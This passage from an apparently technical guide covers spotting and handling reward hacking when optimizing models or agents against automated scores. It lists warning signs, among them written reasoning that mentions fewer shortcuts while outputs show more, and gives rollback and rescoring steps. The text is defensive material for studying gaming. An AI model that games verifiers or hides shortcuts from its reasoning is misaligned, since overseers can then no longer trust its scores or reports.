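| Scanner findings | B |
| Speed | A |
| Cheapness | E |

Cheapness doesn't affect this choice, so the pool provides no evidence about whether agents would game it. E beats A because of speed, despite E's hidden failure. Reranking can't show which other candidates a search would have produced without the score.

Removing a score from training means training again, which may be practical only with a small model or a short run. A team should run the full configuration at least twice to see how much the results vary. Lee and colleagues ran one configuration twice with the same seeds, and on one dataset the second result for held-out fidelity was 2.7 times the first, so a smaller change after removing a score could be noise.

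A team should pause the optimization if it sees any of these signs:

- The training score rises while the held-out score stays flat or falls.
- Reviewers find more wrong outputs among the accepted ones than chance would explain.
- An unrewarded quantity, such as length, keeps moving in one direction.
- Nearly every output gets the maximum on one score, so that score no longer separates good outputs from bad ones.
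- A score improves by more than any known technique could explain.
- The written reasoning mentions fewer shortcuts while the outputs show more.

After pausing, the team should return to the last version that improved on both the training and held-out checks, which in the example is from the third audit. It can then examine the suspicious outputs, add a check for the shortcut and measure the verifier's error rates again. If the team is running a search, it should rescore the whole archive with the new check, because gamed candidates may already be parents. If it moves a held-out check into the reward to close the shortcut, it needs a new held-out check before it resumes.
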